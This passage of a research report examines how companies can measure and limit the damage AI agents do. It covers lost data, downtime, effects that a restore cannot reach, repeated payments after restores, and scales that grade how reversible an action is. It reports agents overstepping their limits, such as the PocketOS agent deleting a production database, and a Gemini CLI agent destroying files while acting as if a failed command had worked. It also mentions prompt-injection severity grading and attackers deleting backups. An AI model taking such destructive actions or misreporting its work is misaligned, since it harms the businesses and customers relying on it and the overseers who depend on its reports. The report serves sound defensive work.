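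The objection is therefore probably right about the typical outage, but a risk assessment also has to count the rare ones. If 99 of every 100 outages cost $5,000 each and the other one does $10 million of harm, that one accounts for about 95% of the total. The objection holds in full for systems that have no thresholds of this kind, such as a hobby website.

It is less clear how far the hospital figures apply to agents. Ransomware often blocks many systems for weeks, and staff have to remove the attacker before they can trust a restored system, whereas an agent that deletes one table may cause an outage of a few hours. The patients in the mortality studies were already in hospital when the attack began, so some of the harm may have come early, but the studies do not separate the first hours from the following days. An agent's mistake in a hospital's records system could plausibly do similar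 harm if recovery took as long.

The harm also depends on what staff can do without the system. Bartock and colleagues recommend that recovery plans include approved workarounds in case a system misses its RTO. A good workaround lengthens the MTD because work continues while the system is down. Hospitals under attack switched to paper records, but their outpatient imaging revenue still fell by 44% in the first week because staff need working computer systems to take and view CT scans.

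## Effects that a restore cannot reach

Even an instant restore would leave some harm, because it changes only data that staff have a copy of and permission to overwrite. Suppose the online shop's agent wrongly cancels 200 orders, and the shop's software refunds each customer and emails a notice. Staff notice within a minute and restore every order record while the shop stays open. The refunds have still left the shop's account, and 200 people have read that their order is cancelled, even though the outcome is (0 hours, 0 hours), a full reversal by those two measures.

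Some agents already have broad powers to act outside a database. Leib mentions Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that opened a shop as an experiment and put an agent in control of hiring, stocking and ordering. Restoring the shop's records to last week's backup would not return the goods delivered since then.

### Kinds of outside effect

Staff can often respond to an outside effect with compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one without undoing it. How much of the effect remains afterwards depends on what kind it is.

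| Outside effect | Possible compensation | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reads a false message | A correction | Anything the customer did before the correction came, such as buying elsewhere |
| A payment settles | A refund, or a request to return the money | Fees, or the whole sum if the recipient refuses |
| An outsider receives private data | A request to delete it, or new passwords | Whatever the outsider has read or copied |
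| Someone gains access to a system | Removing the access | Anything that person copied or changed in the meantime |
| Goods leave the warehouse | A recall | Postage, spoilage and goods that never come back |
| A machine moves | Moving it back | Cut material, damage or injuries |

Of the effects that a restore cannot reach, payments are usually the easiest to make up for, because an equal sum replaces the money, while disclosure is the hardest, because nobody can make people forget information they have read.

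Whether a restore reverses changes to access depends on where the permissions are stored. If the shop keeps them in the database, restoring the 02:00 backup removes any access the agent wrongly granted after that time. It also brings back access the shop has withdrawn since then, so an employee who left the job at 10:00 could log in again.

After a restore, staff may still be unable to find out who saw the data. *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026) describes an accident at a hospital trust in Nottingham, England, which did not involve an AI agent. In August 2026, staff copying a database overwrote an old maternity records system that covered September 2011 to November 2022. The trust recovered the clinical information needed for patient care but could not fully restore the history of who had viewed the records, so in most cases it may be unable to confirm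 whether a particular person looked at a particular record. The trust says that nobody accessed or used the information inappropriately.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand records the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
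- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Recovery point and recovery time measure lost work and delay fairly well. If no complete record exists, work is missing after the restore. If staff need someone else to write the data back, they have to wait, as Grigorev did for AWS. But neither measure changes when an outsider sees or acts on the damage.

The deletion at PocketOS met only the first requirement. Railway had a copy, but Crane could not restore it without the company's help, and customers had already arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of.

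Read strictly, the third requirement rules out almost any change to a live website, since some visitor has probably seen it. Waghmare and Sufi relax the requirement for incidental notifications, such as an automatic alert that a record has changed, but not for content that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders. This seems reasonable for most alerts but is too generous if the alert makes somebody act, for example by sending a technician to a site.

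### The output commit problem

Researchers who study crash recovery knew about this limit long before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews ways for cooperating programs to return to an earlier saved state. It points out that a printer cannot take back a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out, so it treats the outside world as a participant that never rolls back.

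Before a system releases output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. Otherwise a crash could leave a customer holding cash that the bank has no record of paying out. Meeting this requirement is called the output commit problem.

The shop could apply the rule to its order confirmations by, for example, archiving its change log every minute and holding each confirmation email until the log file containing the order is in safe storage. If an agent then destroys the server, the shop may lose up to a minute of orders, but none that it has confirmed by email. Card charges need the same treatment. The rule delays output, which Elnozahy and colleagues count as one of the two drawbacks of dealing with the outside world, along with the slowdown of the system itself.

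The rule guarantees that the shop has a record of what it sent, but not that the shop should have sent it. The survey covers failures in which a program stops, so it does not cover an agent that keeps running and sends 200 false cancellations. To protect against that, the shop would have to hold the output until someone or something has checked it.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to whether it can be reversed. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The program lets the three reservations go through immediately because it can cancel them, although the hotel charges a cancellation fee. It holds the email back and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the program cancels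 the other reservations and discards the email.

In a test of irreversible actions, the program released all 500 valid sends and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result assumes that someone has labelled every action correctly. A payment tool wrongly labelled as reversible would run without waiting. The program releases an email once the task is complete and no earlier conflicting work is outstanding, but it does not check whether the email's contents are true unless the owner adds that check.

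*Cordon* (2026), which proposes a similar boundary around a whole task, describes a trade-off in when to check. An early check can block an action before it does damage, while a later one can use more evidence from the agent's behaviour but may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect.

Holding output allows an action to be cancelled before it takes effect, but only if the hold lasts longer than the detection delay. The shop's staff took half an hour to notice the missing orders table, so a ten-minute hold on emails would not have stopped the false notices unless an automatic check had caught them. A longer hold is harmless for a newsletter but could delay a payment past its noon deadline.

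### Reconciliation with outside records

After a restore, the shop's records no longer match those of the companies and people it deals with. At the hourly order rates used earlier, the shop received 152 orders between the 02:00 backup and the deletion at 15:00. The restored database contains none of these orders, but the payment processor still has the charges and customers still have their confirmations.

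Elnozahy and colleagues call a state inconsistent if one party has received a message that the sender has no record of sending. A system of computers can fix this by rolling back the receiver too, although this can force further rollbacks until the whole system is back at its starting point. The shop cannot roll back its customers, so it has to correct its own records to match theirs, which is called reconciliation.

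Staff compare the processor's list of charges since 02:00 with the restored orders table. A charge without an order points to a lost order, which they enter again. If the list shows a refund from 11:00 for an order that the table marks as paid, they correct the order. If 12 of the 152 customers chose to pay on delivery, with no charge yet, staff can find only 140 of the orders from the processor's list and have to look for the other 12 in the confirmation emails. The emails also show which products people ordered, which the list of charges may not.

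If staff recover only 140 of the 152 lost orders, 12 remain lost, but the actual recovery point stays at 13 hours. Re-entering the 140 orders at five minutes each takes almost 12 hours of staff time.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment histories held by the processor Stripe. The token that let the agent delete the volume at Railway did not let it alter or delete Stripe's records or anyone's email. Records that a restore cannot reach are often also inaccessible to the agent, which makes them useful as a last copy of lost data.

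Outside records include only data exchanged with other systems, so they would not contain a note that an employee typed about a customer's phone call. Elnozahy and colleagues recommend saving each incoming message before the program acts on it, because the sender may be unable to send it again. Brown and Patterson's log of users' requests does this for an e-mail server.

Staff should also not assume that every action in an outside record was correct. If the agent issued false refunds at 14:00, the processor's list will include them. The shop has to record that the money left and then ask for it back.

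The same mismatch can arise when staff or software restore only one step of a task. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be out of date, a program can roll back and rerun the first step, but the invitations have already gone out and may give a time that is no longer on the list. The paper's program restores a single step only if no completed later step has used its result, and otherwise reruns the whole task. It recovered correctly in every such case tested. Rerunning the task finds a valid time, but somebody still has to withdraw the old invitations.

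### Actions that happen twice

A restore can also cause new outside effects. Suppose that at 09:00 the warehouse shipped the previous evening's 24 orders. The 02:00 backup lists those orders as unshipped, so after the restore the shipping program would send all 24 parcels again. Staff should therefore pause every program that ships, pays or sends messages until they have reconciled the records. The shop might reopen at 21:30 but ship nothing until the next day.

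The same thing can happen when a restore returns the agent itself to an earlier point. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The software running the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored state contains no record of the payment, so the agent pays again.

Banks and payment companies carry out a request only once if it arrives twice with the same reference number. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same number, but a language model writes a new request and may make up a new number. The bank then has no reason to connect the two payments. With a simulated bank, all 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 without one did. The checkpoint was just before the payment, so the trials show that repeats happen but not how often they would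 in normal use.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent and saves its progress, and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them. The reports include duplicate emails and repeated charges to customers. Single-use access tokens can also become usable again after a restore, because the restored copy may list them as unused.

An agent framework can repeat actions even when the model makes no mistake. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed scripts and no language model. After the operating system killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated completed actions although its documentation says that it resumes "without re-running completed work". In another test, several processes resumed the same paused task at once, and in 36 of 40 configurations the action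 ran once for every process, so one human approval could lead to several payments.

A log of the agent's outside actions prevents most repeats after a restore, as long as the restore does not roll back the log too. Before each action, the software around the agent records the action with a reference number, and afterwards it records the result. If the restored agent tries the action again, it gets the recorded result instead. If the entry for a payment has no result, the payment may or may not have gone through, because the reply can get lost after the bank has paid. The software then has to ask the bank about that reference number or repeat the request with the same one.

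The software should supply the reference number. Mohammadi and colleagues assign this to the code that connects the agent to each tool. For the shop, the number could be the order number plus the word "refund", which stays the same however often the agent writes the request.

Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as times and reference numbers. If the amount and recipient match, the agent gets the old result. They have not built this yet, and it could wrongly block the second payment when a customer is owed two equal ones. Khan built a fix for the resumed tasks that requires each process to claim the approval in shared storage before it acts. When several processes tried to resume the same task, one went ahead and the software refused the rest.

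### A third entry

The pair (lost work, downtime) needs a third entry for the outside effects that remain after compensation. Suppose each of the 200 cancelled orders was worth $50, and each cancellation notice mistakenly showed another customer's address. Staff send corrections, and 180 customers pay again, but the other 20 have already bought elsewhere. The outcome is 0 hours of lost work, 0 hours of downtime, and a third entry of $1,000 in lost sales and 200 disclosed addresses.

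Part of this entry is easy to put in numbers. A company that uses the penalty rates of Keeton and colleagues can add refunds, fees, postage and lost sales to the cost of lost data and downtime. It can also add compensation that costs money, such as the hotel's cancellation fee.

The addresses have no such price, because the harm depends on what 200 strangers do with them, and most will probably do nothing. Staff can count the people affected, but a count gives a customer's address the same weight as a patient's diagnosis. Listing such effects separately is more informative than inventing a dollar figure, although two lists may be impossible to rank.

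Software can list these effects. When a task fails, Mohammadi and colleagues' program labels each effect as clean if compensation succeeded, leaked if it was irreversible and got out before the program called off the task, and unresolved if compensation failed, left a cost or did not exist. The number of leaked and unresolved effects is a simple measure of what remains. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the stored records that led to it, so that staff who discover a wrong record can find the payments and messages that followed from it.

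The entry also needs a date, because a leaked file can reach more people a year later. Lost work and downtime normally stop growing once recovery ends. Staff can enter zero only if they have a complete log of what the agent did outside the system. If the log is missing, as the viewing history was in Nottingham, the entry is unknown.

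## How existing scales grade the reversibility of agent actions

Staff learn how much data a recovery loses and how long it takes only by carrying it out, but a company deciding whether an agent may run a command needs an estimate beforehand. In 2026, agent researchers published several scales that could help. Most grade actions by whether they can be undone, and none includes the hours of data lost or the time the undo takes.

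### Sorting actions into classes

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their minds while an agent is still working. In one of their tests, the user first asks for an indoor dinner and then wants an outdoor barbecue. The cost of such a change depends on what the agent has already done, so they sort actions into four classes:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent. (In computing, the word usually describes an action that has the same effect however often someone repeats it.)
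- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent sets a flag and can unset it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee, for example.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

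From the classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

If six of an agent's eight tools are idempotent or reversible, its ratio of such tools to all tools is 0.75. The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts. But it counts tools rather than calls, so adding two read-only tools raises it to 0.8, although the agent can still do just as much damage.

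Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking n actions will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ)n that are costly or impossible to undo. This would hold if the agent used all its tools about equally often. For example, an agent with one tool for reading files and one for sending emails has a ρ of 0.5. If it reads ten files and sends one email, the formula gives at least 5.5 actions that are costly or impossible to undo, but only the email is.

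They also argue that compensable actions carry unavoidable costs. If the user's new wishes conflict with a booking the agent has already made, someone has to pay the cancellation fee, however good the model or plan is. If the wishes conflict with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy them. Both points follow from the definitions. The more useful conclusion is that a company can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

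The argument is weaker for reversible actions, whose undo cost they describe as "typically small". For an exact restore of a 10 TB database, the data transfer alone takes more than five hours. Their theory allows any additive cost measure, so it could use the penalty rates of Keeton and colleagues but not a threshold such as the maximum tolerable downtime.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) has a similar division into reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions for agents that operate programs through the screen. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely the agent may act:

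| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets their three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action affects access or availability | Ask every time |
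| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can make up for | Never act alone |

R3 is a useful addition because the four-class scale has no separate class for a deletion that an outside company has to undo. The PocketOS deletion was of this kind, since only Railway could restore the newest data. An action the software does not recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted description of the tool supports a lower class.

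### Scoring the undo

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes any data, the paper's program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It relies on rules that a person, called the curator, has written for each tool.

| Kind of undo step | Score |
|---|---|
| Another action is the exact inverse | w |
| The undo works only under some condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
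| A further action compensates, at a loss | w(1 − w_loss) |
| No undo, because the action uses something up or affects the outside world | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the rule, and w_loss is a weight for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is under 0.80. With w = 0.95 and w_loss = 0.10, a step scores 0.855 and the call can go ahead. With w_loss = 0.20, it scores 0.76 and the program blocks the call.

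Because the weakest step sets the score, adding harmless steps cannot raise the score of a sequence that contains an irreversible one. But ten steps that each lose 10% score the same as a single step that loses 10%. The program adds up the losses only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

The score is also coarser than it looks. Kang and colleagues found only four values among 979 sequences that passed: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. Each value came from a particular kind of rule, so in practice the scores worked as classes too.

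### Reversibility as one factor of risk

Two other scales include reversibility alongside other kinds of risk. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edit recorded agent sessions to change one of six risk factors at a time, then check how a model continues. Besides reversibility, the factors are how harmful the action itself is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect.

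They define reversibility as how far staff can restore the affected thing, including whether anyone can undo the practical consequences. This factor also covers whether backups exist. A typical edit replaces a deletion that only hides a file with one that removes it permanently. Language models check that each edit changed reversibility and little else, so each comparison is between a more and a less reversible version of the same scenario.

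*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst thing an agent did after an attacker planted instructions in material the agent read. The levels run from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of increasingly severe actions. At L2 the agent completed a reversible action that affected only its user, and at L3 an irreversible one. Effects on other people or shared data count as L4, and giving someone new access counts as L5.

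The scoring program checks for new access first, then for effects on others, and only then for reversibility. Reversibility therefore affects the score only when the damage is limited to the user's own things.

### Where the grades come from

Most of these scales require somebody to decide what each tool does and how staff or software could undo it. Sometimes the answer is obvious. Liquibase, a program that manages changes to a database's structure, can automatically reverse the creation of a table by dropping it. It cannot automatically reverse a drop because, according to its documentation, the database could have been in many different states beforehand. Whether staff can recover the table depends on the copies they have, which the command's name does not show.

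Owiredu-Ashley gives each tool a fixed grade of reversible or irreversible. Deleting a file counts as irreversible because the simulated drive in the tests could not restore files. The same tool would need a different grade on a drive with version history. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this and writes that anyone using the scale elsewhere must redo the table of tools.

Waghmare and Sufi produced a much larger registry, which grades 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It places 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The grades are draft judgements that they prepared with help from AI.

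To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the correct class for each tool, so a mismatch doesn't show which rating is wrong. Agreement is not proof of correctness either, since Sufi is one of the two authors and an AI proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. In at least one proposal, the AI wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, because it overlooked an option that saves the tool's output to a file.

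The sample also overrepresented R1 and R2, where the ratings differed most, because it included every tool in those classes but only 34 of the 333 in R0. Weighting the results by class size raises the agreement to about 74%, but both sets of ratings were AI-assisted and may share the same mistakes.

The result for R1 is more worrying than the overall figure. The review kept one of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Under the suggested rules, an agent may use an R1 tool without asking, so an optimistic label does the most harm in this class. The two sets of ratings partly reflect different assumptions about who may carry out the recovery and whether outsiders could have seen the change.

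Even careful raters could not settle some cases with a single label. In another of their experiments, an agent closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three browsers. The registry has only one class, R3, for closing a tab.

### What the tests measured

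Zhai and colleagues came closest to measuring lost work. They ran 1,008 simulated tasks in which the user changed the request after the agent had taken a compensable action that conflicted with the new request. Their method resumes from just before the earliest conflicting action. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A language model judged the results about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But the tools were simulated and already labelled with their classes, so the test doesn't show how much data a real undo would lose or how long it would take.

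Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have required approval before all 29 of those actions, whereas a simple rule requiring approval before any change would have covered 18. The other 11 were covered because their rules treat visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. The replay therefore supports tracking disclosure more than it supports dividing actions into five classes.

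Kang and colleagues measured task reward, which is higher when an agent completes a simulated customer's request correctly. They tested six models as customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. With their program in place, mean reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose most for four weaker models at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. It fell for the two strongest models at the airline and for five of the six models at the shop.

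Reward does not measure how much harm the program prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 calls it refused as harmful or harmless. Many of the refusals at the shop were for returns and exchanges, which the program blocks because they affect the outside world, though a customer may legitimately want them.

Another of their tests suggests that the airline gains may not come from grading reversibility. When they restricted the program to exact inverses, it refused nearly every change because the airline's rules contain none. Reward still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full set of undo rules. Refusing changes may have kept weak agents from making mistakes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown an advantage over a program that blocks almost everything.

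The tests of the two broader scales provide even less evidence about recovery. Shang and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 1,249 scenarios. For nine of the models, they counted how often a model that had acted safely in the original scenario acted unsafely after they edited it. This happened in 45 of 86 cases when they removed oversight and in 14 of 78 when they increased the number of people or things affected. They give no such count for reversibility, so it is unclear whether models become more careful when an action is harder to undo.

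Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade 188 of the recorded sessions. The models agreed closely, with a score of 0.91 where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows different graders can apply the scale the same way, but they could all wrongly grade a deletion as irreversible if the log didn't show that a backup existed.

*Always-On Agents* found the same gap in research on agents' stored state. Of the 27 works that offered a way to roll back, none reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or what resources it used. The survey notes that database engineers already measure recovery with recovery points and recovery times, but researchers on agent memory have not adopted these measures.

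### One dropped table on every scale

Suppose again that an agent drops the online shop's orders table, which has an instant backup at 02:00 and takes 6.5 hours to recover. If the agent drops the table at 15:00, the restore loses 13 hours of data, or 152 orders. If it does so at 02:10, the restore loses 10 minutes of data and probably no orders.

None of the published work grades this exact case, so the grades below apply each scale's definitions to it.

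| Scale | Dropped at 02:10, 10 minutes lost | Dropped at 15:00, 13 hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent to irreversible | Compensable | Compensable |
| R0 to R4 | R3, or R4 on a strict reading | R3, or R4 on a strict reading |
| Undo score, 0 to 1 | 0.855 with the example weights | 0.855 with the example weights |
| Reversibility as a risk factor | More reversible than with no backup | More reversible than with no backup |
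| Severity, L0 to L6 | L4 | L4 |

The grades are the same in both columns. They would also be the same if the recovery took ten minutes instead of 6.5 hours.

The first two scales also make the drop awkward to grade. The restored part of the table is recoverable, but the orders since 02:00 are unique data without a backup, which Zhai and colleagues would call irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi grade an action by its worst effect. Read strictly, their rule makes the drop R4 even if only one order from 02:05 is missing. If the owner accepts that loss, the drop is R3, because staff have to run the restore and the shop closes in the meantime.

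A snapshot taken just before the drop could change the class to R1, but only if the agent itself could restore it and nobody outside had noticed the missing table. Waghmare and Sufi allow this exception once the program has confirmed the snapshot. Better preparation can therefore change the class, but the difference between 10 minutes and 13 hours does not.

The severity scale grades attacks, so to use it we have to assume that an attacker instructed the agent to drop the table. The action is then graded L4 because the table is shared, and it would be L4 even if the shop had no backup.

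The undo score is 0 unless the curator wrote a rule that a restore compensates for a drop. With that rule and the weights from the earlier example, the score is 0.855 at any hour.

### Drill results in place of hand-set weights

The undo score would be the easiest of these scales to connect to measured recoveries, because it already contains a weight for what the undo fails to recover. At present the curator sets w_loss by hand, using units such as a fraction of a fee, a number of log entries or a delay in days. For a restore, the shop could calculate it instead:

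w_loss = the larger of (actual recovery point / RPO) and (actual recovery time / RTO), up to a maximum of 1

Before the command runs, the age of the newest usable backup can serve as an estimate of the actual recovery point. A recovery drill measures the actual recovery time.

The shop's orders table has an RTO of 4 hours, so a 6.5-hour restore gives w_loss = 1 and a score of 0 whatever the age of the backup. The program would never let an agent drop this table, which seems right. If the shop also had a table of product reviews with the same backup, an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of 48 hours, the two drops would now get different scores with w = 1 and the same 6.5-hour restore.

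| | Dropped at 02:10 | Dropped at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery point / RPO | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| Recovery time / RTO | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Result at the 0.80 threshold | Allowed | Refused |

A shop could also use drills to set w, the confidence that the undo works. After 20 successful drills out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, so a cautious shop would set w at 0.86. The drop at 02:10 would then score 0.74, and the program would block it. The shop would need 39 successful drills in a row for the cautious score to reach 0.80.

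This approach also has weaknesses. The score depends on the owner's targets, so a careless owner who sets an RPO of a month would get high scores for poor backups. The score also leaves out effects outside the system and whatever people add to the table between the damage and its discovery. Kang and colleagues have not tested anything like this approach.

The loss can be measured in at least some settings, as the session counts in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* show. But a company cannot estimate the loss over a longer backup interval just by multiplying such counts, because an agent may change the same object repeatedly.

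### The case for coarse classes

The main advantage of classes is that a company can assign them on the day it installs a tool, before any action and without a drill. Of the 536 tools in the registry, 203 are in a class other than R0. If a drill for each took 6.5 hours, one round would take more than 1,300 hours, and the results would go out of date as the systems changed. Waghmare and Sufi ran recovery experiments on only six tools from their Git and database servers, using small test files and databases.

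Precise weights may also matter less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues tried 58 combinations of loss weights with one model, and the gain or loss in reward stayed within 0.053 of its original value. The choice of threshold mattered more in a separate analysis, where raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share of airline decisions with at least one acceptable option from 37% to 18%.

Classes also cover effects outside the system, which a drill would miss. Sending customers' addresses to a stranger is R4, though a drill would show no lost data and no downtime. The R4 class is a far better guide to whether the agent should do it alone.

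If a company requires a person to approve every action graded R2 or above, a finer grade would not change when the agent has to ask, but it could change the person's answer. A request labeled "R3, hard to recover" gives the approver little information at 15:00, when the restore would lose 152 orders. At 02:10, the same label would probably make them more cautious about the data than they need to be.

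## Using recovery measures in agent risk assessments

A company can measure lost work and downtime in recovery drills and use the results to decide what its agents may do on their own. So far, researchers and AI companies have rarely measured recovery this way.

### Present practice

The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* found rollback in 27 of 435 works and recovery figures in none. The subject is new, as none of the surveyed works from before 2025 offered rollback and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

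The survey proposes a test to fill the gap. Researchers would damage an agent's stored state with false records, outdated facts and half-finished writes. They would then measure how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses and how much time and computing it takes, and compare the results with a stated objective. The survey's pilot checks whether a memory system records a rollback, but not how quickly the rollback works or how much computing it takes.

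*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this four months later, although "recovery" there means finishing a task correctly after a fault rather than getting data back. Agents did each task twice, once without a fault and once with the connection dropping after an action such as a payment went through but before the agent received the confirmation.

The agents completed the undisturbed task in 2,406 of 2,880 trials, but they also completed the disturbed one in only 47% of those. When the software simply retried the action, 53% of trials produced duplicate effects. Attaching a reference number to each request prevented every duplicate on the three tasks whose servers checked the number. The main study used two small models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models.

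*Safe to Resume* (2026) cites a business survey from the same year in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. Neither figure measures how complete the reversals were or how long they took.

Reversibility plays a different part in AI laboratories' reports on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the threats from misaligned models used inside the company into reversible and irreversible, and argues that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from both. Its appendix on safeguards covers monitoring, blocking and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can affect). No heading in its chapter on misalignment refers to lost data, recovery times or drills.

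Backup vendors have been quicker to connect agents with recovery targets. Druva argues in a post that companies should not rely on their RPOs and RTOs, because an agent can delete data in seconds under a valid account and may be able to delete the backups too. Druva, which sells this kind of service, recommends keeping backups in a separate environment where no account can delete them.

Druva's advice is sound, but its post overstates the damage in one incident and uses "RPO" confusingly. The incident matches PocketOS, with a nine-second deletion and a three-month-old copy. Druva writes that the deleted backups could not be recovered, but Railway did recover the data. Druva also writes that a company whose agent can reach the backups has a "real RPO" of zero. An RPO of zero normally means that no data may be lost, but Druva uses it to mean that no recovery point would be left.

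### Recovery targets required by law

Article 12 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022) already requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account how critical the function is and how its failure could affect the market. They must also test their backup and restore procedures periodically.

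When these companies restore backups on their own equipment, they must use systems physically and logically separate from the damaged one. After an incident, they must check the data, including any rebuilt from outside records. Clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller in financial trades, must be able to recover every transaction in progress at the time of the disruption.

The Act requires companies to record results as well as targets. They must classify incidents by criteria that include downtime and data losses, and larger companies must estimate their yearly losses from major incidents if the authorities ask. A bank whose agent deletes a table would therefore have to collect much of the data needed to measure lost work and downtime.

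Article 12 applies whatever the cause of damage, so it covers damage by agents without mentioning them. Article 11 requires larger companies to include cyber-attacks and switches to backup equipment in their test plans. Article 15 calls for more detailed standards, which must also cover the failure of a critical function and the insolvency of a technology supplier. None of these scenarios is specifically about an agent's mistake, so a bank could probably pass its yearly tests without testing for one. Small institutions under the Act's simplified rules need backup measures and regular tests, but Article 12 does not apply to them.

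### What the agent can change

An assessment could start with a list of everything the agent's credentials allow it to change, along with any other credentials it can read. Vanlightly's blog post *Remediation*, written after the Replit incident, suggests useful questions for this stage: what damage the agent's tools and permissions allow, whether each damaging action can be undone, and who should do the repair.

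For every system on the list, the company also needs to know where the backups are stored and whether the agent's credentials for that system can delete them. It should also note what the agent can send outside the company, such as emails and refunds, because restoring a backup won't reverse those.

The owner then sets tolerances for each system: an RPO, an RTO, an MTD and a limit on outside effects, such as $500 in wrong refunds. The owner should ideally do this before any drill, because someone who knows that a restore takes six hours may be tempted to accept six hours as the tolerance.

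### Drills with the agent's credentials

In an ordinary recovery drill, an administrator might delete a table and restore it from last night's backup. This shows that the backup works, but an agent might have deleted the backup too. The company should cause the damage with the agent's credentials, on a test copy of the system that has the same permissions and its own backups. A script can do this without waiting for a real agent to make a mistake.

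The script should also try to delete the backups. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, an attacker with the agent's permissions failed to destroy backups kept under a separate account, and restoring from those backups repaired every corruption the researchers tested. The paper does not settle how to choose a backup that predates the attack, so a drill should require staff to choose one themselves.

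The test system also needs simulated customers who keep placing orders during the drill. Without them, a restore that erases three days of later work would appear to lose nothing. Staff shouldn't know when the drill will start, or the detection delay will be unrealistically short.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about agents that change their own instructions and tools, recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure. Restoring an old prompt may not be enough, because the agent may also need its earlier settings, tool versions and memory format. If a company's agent can change these, a recovery drill should end only when the agent is also working again.

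Letting the agent repair its own damage would be risky, because it may have lost track of what it did. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

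*Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that even the strongest, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited ability to return the computer to an earlier state. The best open-source model succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, and a company could find out by running some recovery drills with the agent in charge. Until it has, it should plan for staff or ordinary software to do the recovery.

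Effects on outside systems need a separate drill. The company can cut the connection just after a test payment goes through, as Sah and colleagues did, then count the payments in the payment system's records rather than relying on the agent's report.

### Recording the results

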